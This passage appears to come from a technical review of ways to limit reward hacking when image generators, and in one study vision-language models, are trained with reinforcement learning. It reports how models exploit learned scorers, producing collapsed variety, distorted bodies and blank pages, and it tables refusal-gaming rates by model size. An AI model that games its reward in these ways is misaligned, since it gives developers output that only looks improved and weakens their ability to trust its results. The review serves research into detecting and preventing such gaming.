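GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty, and most held-out scores stayed close to the original generator's. With GenEval as the reward, however, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27, while the ordinary penalty raised it to 10.17. With text accuracy as the reward, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and variety fell from 21.60 to 21.03.

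The choice of images depends on the other scorers disagreeing with the reward, so an exploit that all three overrate is not penalized. Replacing the reference model creates another weakness, because nothing then limits the generator's total drift from its starting point. In the earlier example, $\beta = 0.2$ held the exploit to 1.5% of the output. If that generator became the new reference and trained again with the same $\beta$, the exploit's share would reach 69%.

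### Correcting the size of updates

Some of the damage comes from the training algorithm. For each denoising step, GRPO divides the step's probability under the updated generator by its probability under the version that made the image. A safeguard called clipping should stop the algorithm from reinforcing the step further if this ratio moves too far from 1.

*GRPO-Guard* explains why clipping fails in flow-matching models. Each step draws from a Gaussian with some spread $s$. If an update shifts the Gaussian's mean by $\Delta$, the logarithm of the ratio is

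$$\log r = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\cdot\epsilon}{s},$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative, so the ratio tends to be below 1. Steps from high-scoring images then rarely reach the upper limit. In the Flow-GRPO run that the team examined, none did. The correction removes the first term and rescales the second, so that one limit works for every step. The team also adjusted the weights of the steps, because some had been influencing the generator about twenty times as much as others.

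When trained on text accuracy, the corrected and ordinary versions reached almost the same accuracy, 0.93 and 0.94. An average of three image-quality scores, set at 1 for the original generator, fell to 0.88 in the ordinary run but only to 0.99 in the corrected one. With GenEval as the reward, the average fell to 0.84 in the ordinary run and 0.89 in the corrected one, so the correction prevented only about a third of the loss. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that the correction cannot remove reward hacking that comes from the reward model. Its supplement reports a further test in which both methods had a KL penalty, and the corrected method also learned faster than Flow-GRPO.

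The choice of algorithm also matters for likelihood rewards. When BAGEL scored its own images, Huang and colleagues got a GenEval score of 85.3 with Flow-GRPO and 89.5 with AWM. Liu and colleagues also used AWM, partly because it avoids the extra sampling noise that Flow-GRPO adds for exploration. The GenEval scores show how well each algorithm improved the generator, but not how well it resisted reward hacking.

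### Updating the reward model

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the generator changes. Mao and colleagues collected reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, and compared the average PickScore of those images with that of images from their own generator. Whenever their own generator's average was higher, they took it as a sign of reward hacking. They then trained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the reference images higher.

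This hardly reduced the gain in PickScore, which reached 22.78 instead of 22.82. Human evaluators preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary Flow-GRPO training 70% of the time when judging quality. But training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original generator, so the updates had not removed all of PickScore's bias.

Replacing PickScore with a small classifier brought broader gains. The classifier used DINOv2 features and learned to distinguish the reference images from the generated ones. GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69. Evaluators preferred the look of the resulting images 72.4% of the time when comparing them with the original generator's.

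This approach relies on the reference images being better than the generator's own. A generator can get a high reward by copying Qwen-Image's style, including any faults. If the reference images often show hands with six fingers, the classifier is unlikely to learn to penalise a sixth finger.

Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that covering a reinforcement learning distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, might raise the final true score by $b\,d\log k$ compared with a single stage. Four stages would add $1.4\,b\,d$, and sixteen would add twice that. This assumes new human judgements at every stage and constant coefficients, and neither assumption holds for Mao's method.

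### Rewards computed over groups of images

A reward computed for one image at a time cannot measure whether the images all look alike. To address this, He and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and measured each one's distance from its nearest neighbour in the features of an image-recognition network. They multiplied an image's advantage by this distance only if the advantage was positive, so that bad images gained nothing by being unusual. With GenEval as the reward, this raised the variety score from 19.98 to 24.95, compared with 21.84 for the original generator.

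The adjustment works only while the generator still produces some variety. If all 24 images already share a style, none is distinct enough to receive a much higher reward than the others. The adjustment also relies on the original reward for identifying good images.

When output likelihood is the reward, a developer could score a whole batch by how closely its log-densities match those of real photographs, as *Shaping Useful Noise* did to judge datasets. A score that matched only the mean and spread of the log-densities could still be exploited, for example by a mix of blank images with different amounts of added grain.

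### Combined rewards

Combining rewards helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose a developer averages the reward from the earlier example with a second one that scores the exploit like any other image. The exploit's advantage falls from 1 to 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its share of the output falls from 69% to 1.5%. If the second reward also overrated the exploit by 1 unit, the share would stay at 69%. Doubling $\beta$ with the original reward alone would also reduce the share to 1.5%. Averaging improves on that if the second reward scores the exploit lower than ordinary images, or if it also rewards real improvements.

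The choice of second reward matters. When Mao et al. trained on text accuracy and PickScore together, text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below where it started. They had more success combining text accuracy with each image's CLIP similarity to a reference image. Evaluators preferred the look of the resulting images 85.3% of the time over images from training on text accuracy alone. When He et al. trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO.

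A combination of rewards also misses anything that none of them measures. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, HPS and an object detector together did not prevent distorted bodies, but adding ArtifactReward improved realism.

### Early stopping on a held-out measure

Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged. The developer checks a held-out measure during training and keeps the last version of the generator before that measure declines. This takes little extra computation, but training may end while the generator could still improve at the task, and the method only catches problems that affect the held-out measure.

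*GRPO-Guard* gives an example of what such measures can miss. After ordinary Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward had risen from 1.00 to 1.16, so a developer using that average would have kept training. But the generator was producing nearly identical faces from different random seeds, and its people had distorted proportions. All three measures are learned image scores, and two are CLIP-like preference models, as PickScore is.

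A better check would include a measure that works differently from the reward, such as human ratings or a measure of variety. Frequent checks also matter, since one video generator lost most of its motion within 100 training steps.

### Whether self-rewarding reduces the shift or hides it

Huang and colleagues suggest that a generator's own scoring side may suit its images better than an outside model does. This is a plausible reason to expect a smaller distribution shift at the start of training, but it is less convincing later on. If the scoring side stays fixed, the generated images can still drift away from its training data. If it changes along with the generator, it may adapt to the new images, but it may also stop penalizing their faults.

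Training the generator and the scorer on the same data also makes them more likely to share errors. For an exploit to spread, the generator has to produce it and the scorer has to overrate it. An outside scorer trained on different images is less likely to share the generator's errors, though it may have other weaknesses.

To tell these effects apart, a developer could save images throughout a self-scored run and have several outside models score them afterwards. If the generator's own score kept rising while the outside likelihoods levelled off or fell, there would be a problem that self-scoring did not detect. The published benchmark results show no such divergence. They suggest that shared errors did not cancel the benefits over 380 steps, at least for following prompts.

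### What larger models fix

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of scale on vision-language models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for words from a reference answer, and a third added a check for words describing the picture. The table shows the percentage of answers that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking.

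| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With words from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With words about the picture as well | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models exploited every reward less, but improving the reward could matter more than increasing model size. The 4-billion-parameter model with the second reward did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model with the first. Reinforcement learning made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse under the first reward and 26.4% under the second, even though the second reward improved the average answer.

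The third reward did worse than the second at every size, probably because a model could score well on it by naming objects without using the image properly. But on chart questions, using a vision-language model to check the visual evidence reduced reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the two checks were used on different tasks, but it suggests that extra visual information helps only if the check is reliable.

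These results apply only indirectly to image generators. Yao and colleagues enlarged the model being trained, not the reward model, and all their models, including the judge, came from the Qwen3-VL family. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resisted optimisation better, but in text. For prompt likelihood, researchers have measured how much benchmark results improve with larger scorers, with mixed findings, but not whether larger scorers are harder to exploit.

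The study also included a stress test with a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Across model sizes, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, which limits the effect of a huge reward. If fifteen of sixteen outputs tie and the other scores higher, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether it leads by 5 points or by 0.005. The division therefore helps against large exploits but can do harm when differences are tiny, because it gives them too much weight. He and colleagues found that removing it slightly reduced the damage to held-out image scores.

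### Remedies tested with likelihood rewards

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from CLIP-like scores, object detectors and text-reading programs. The main experiments with likelihood rewards tested few of the remedies.

| Remedy | Evidence with likelihood or confidence rewards |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | GvU trained for 12,000 steps with one, but without a comparison run; SOLACE sometimes produced blank images despite one |
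| Penalty on suspicious images only | Not tested |
| GRPO-Guard's correction | Not tested |
| Reward model updated against reference images | Not tested |
| Variety bonus within a group | Not tested for images; VIPER's agents needed a related exploration bonus |
| Combined rewards | Tested for answer-token probability, with ArtifactReward added to HPS or ORM |
| Early stopping on a held-out measure | No systematic test |

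GRPO-Guard's correction should carry over most easily, because it fixes a fault in the denoising steps that doesn't depend on the reward. Penalising only suspicious images could also work with prompt likelihood if the other scorers make different mistakes. CLIP would be a poor choice for catching a generator that writes its prompt on a blank page, because it also responds to written words. An aesthetic predictor might do better, since it ignores the prompt and is unlikely to score such a page highly.

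Updating the reward model is harder to combine with prompt likelihood. If a developer trains the vision-language model to score reference images above generated ones, its output may no longer be a good estimate of how probable the prompt is given the image. A safer design would keep that model frozen and train a separate classifier on the reference images. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each part of the combined reward.
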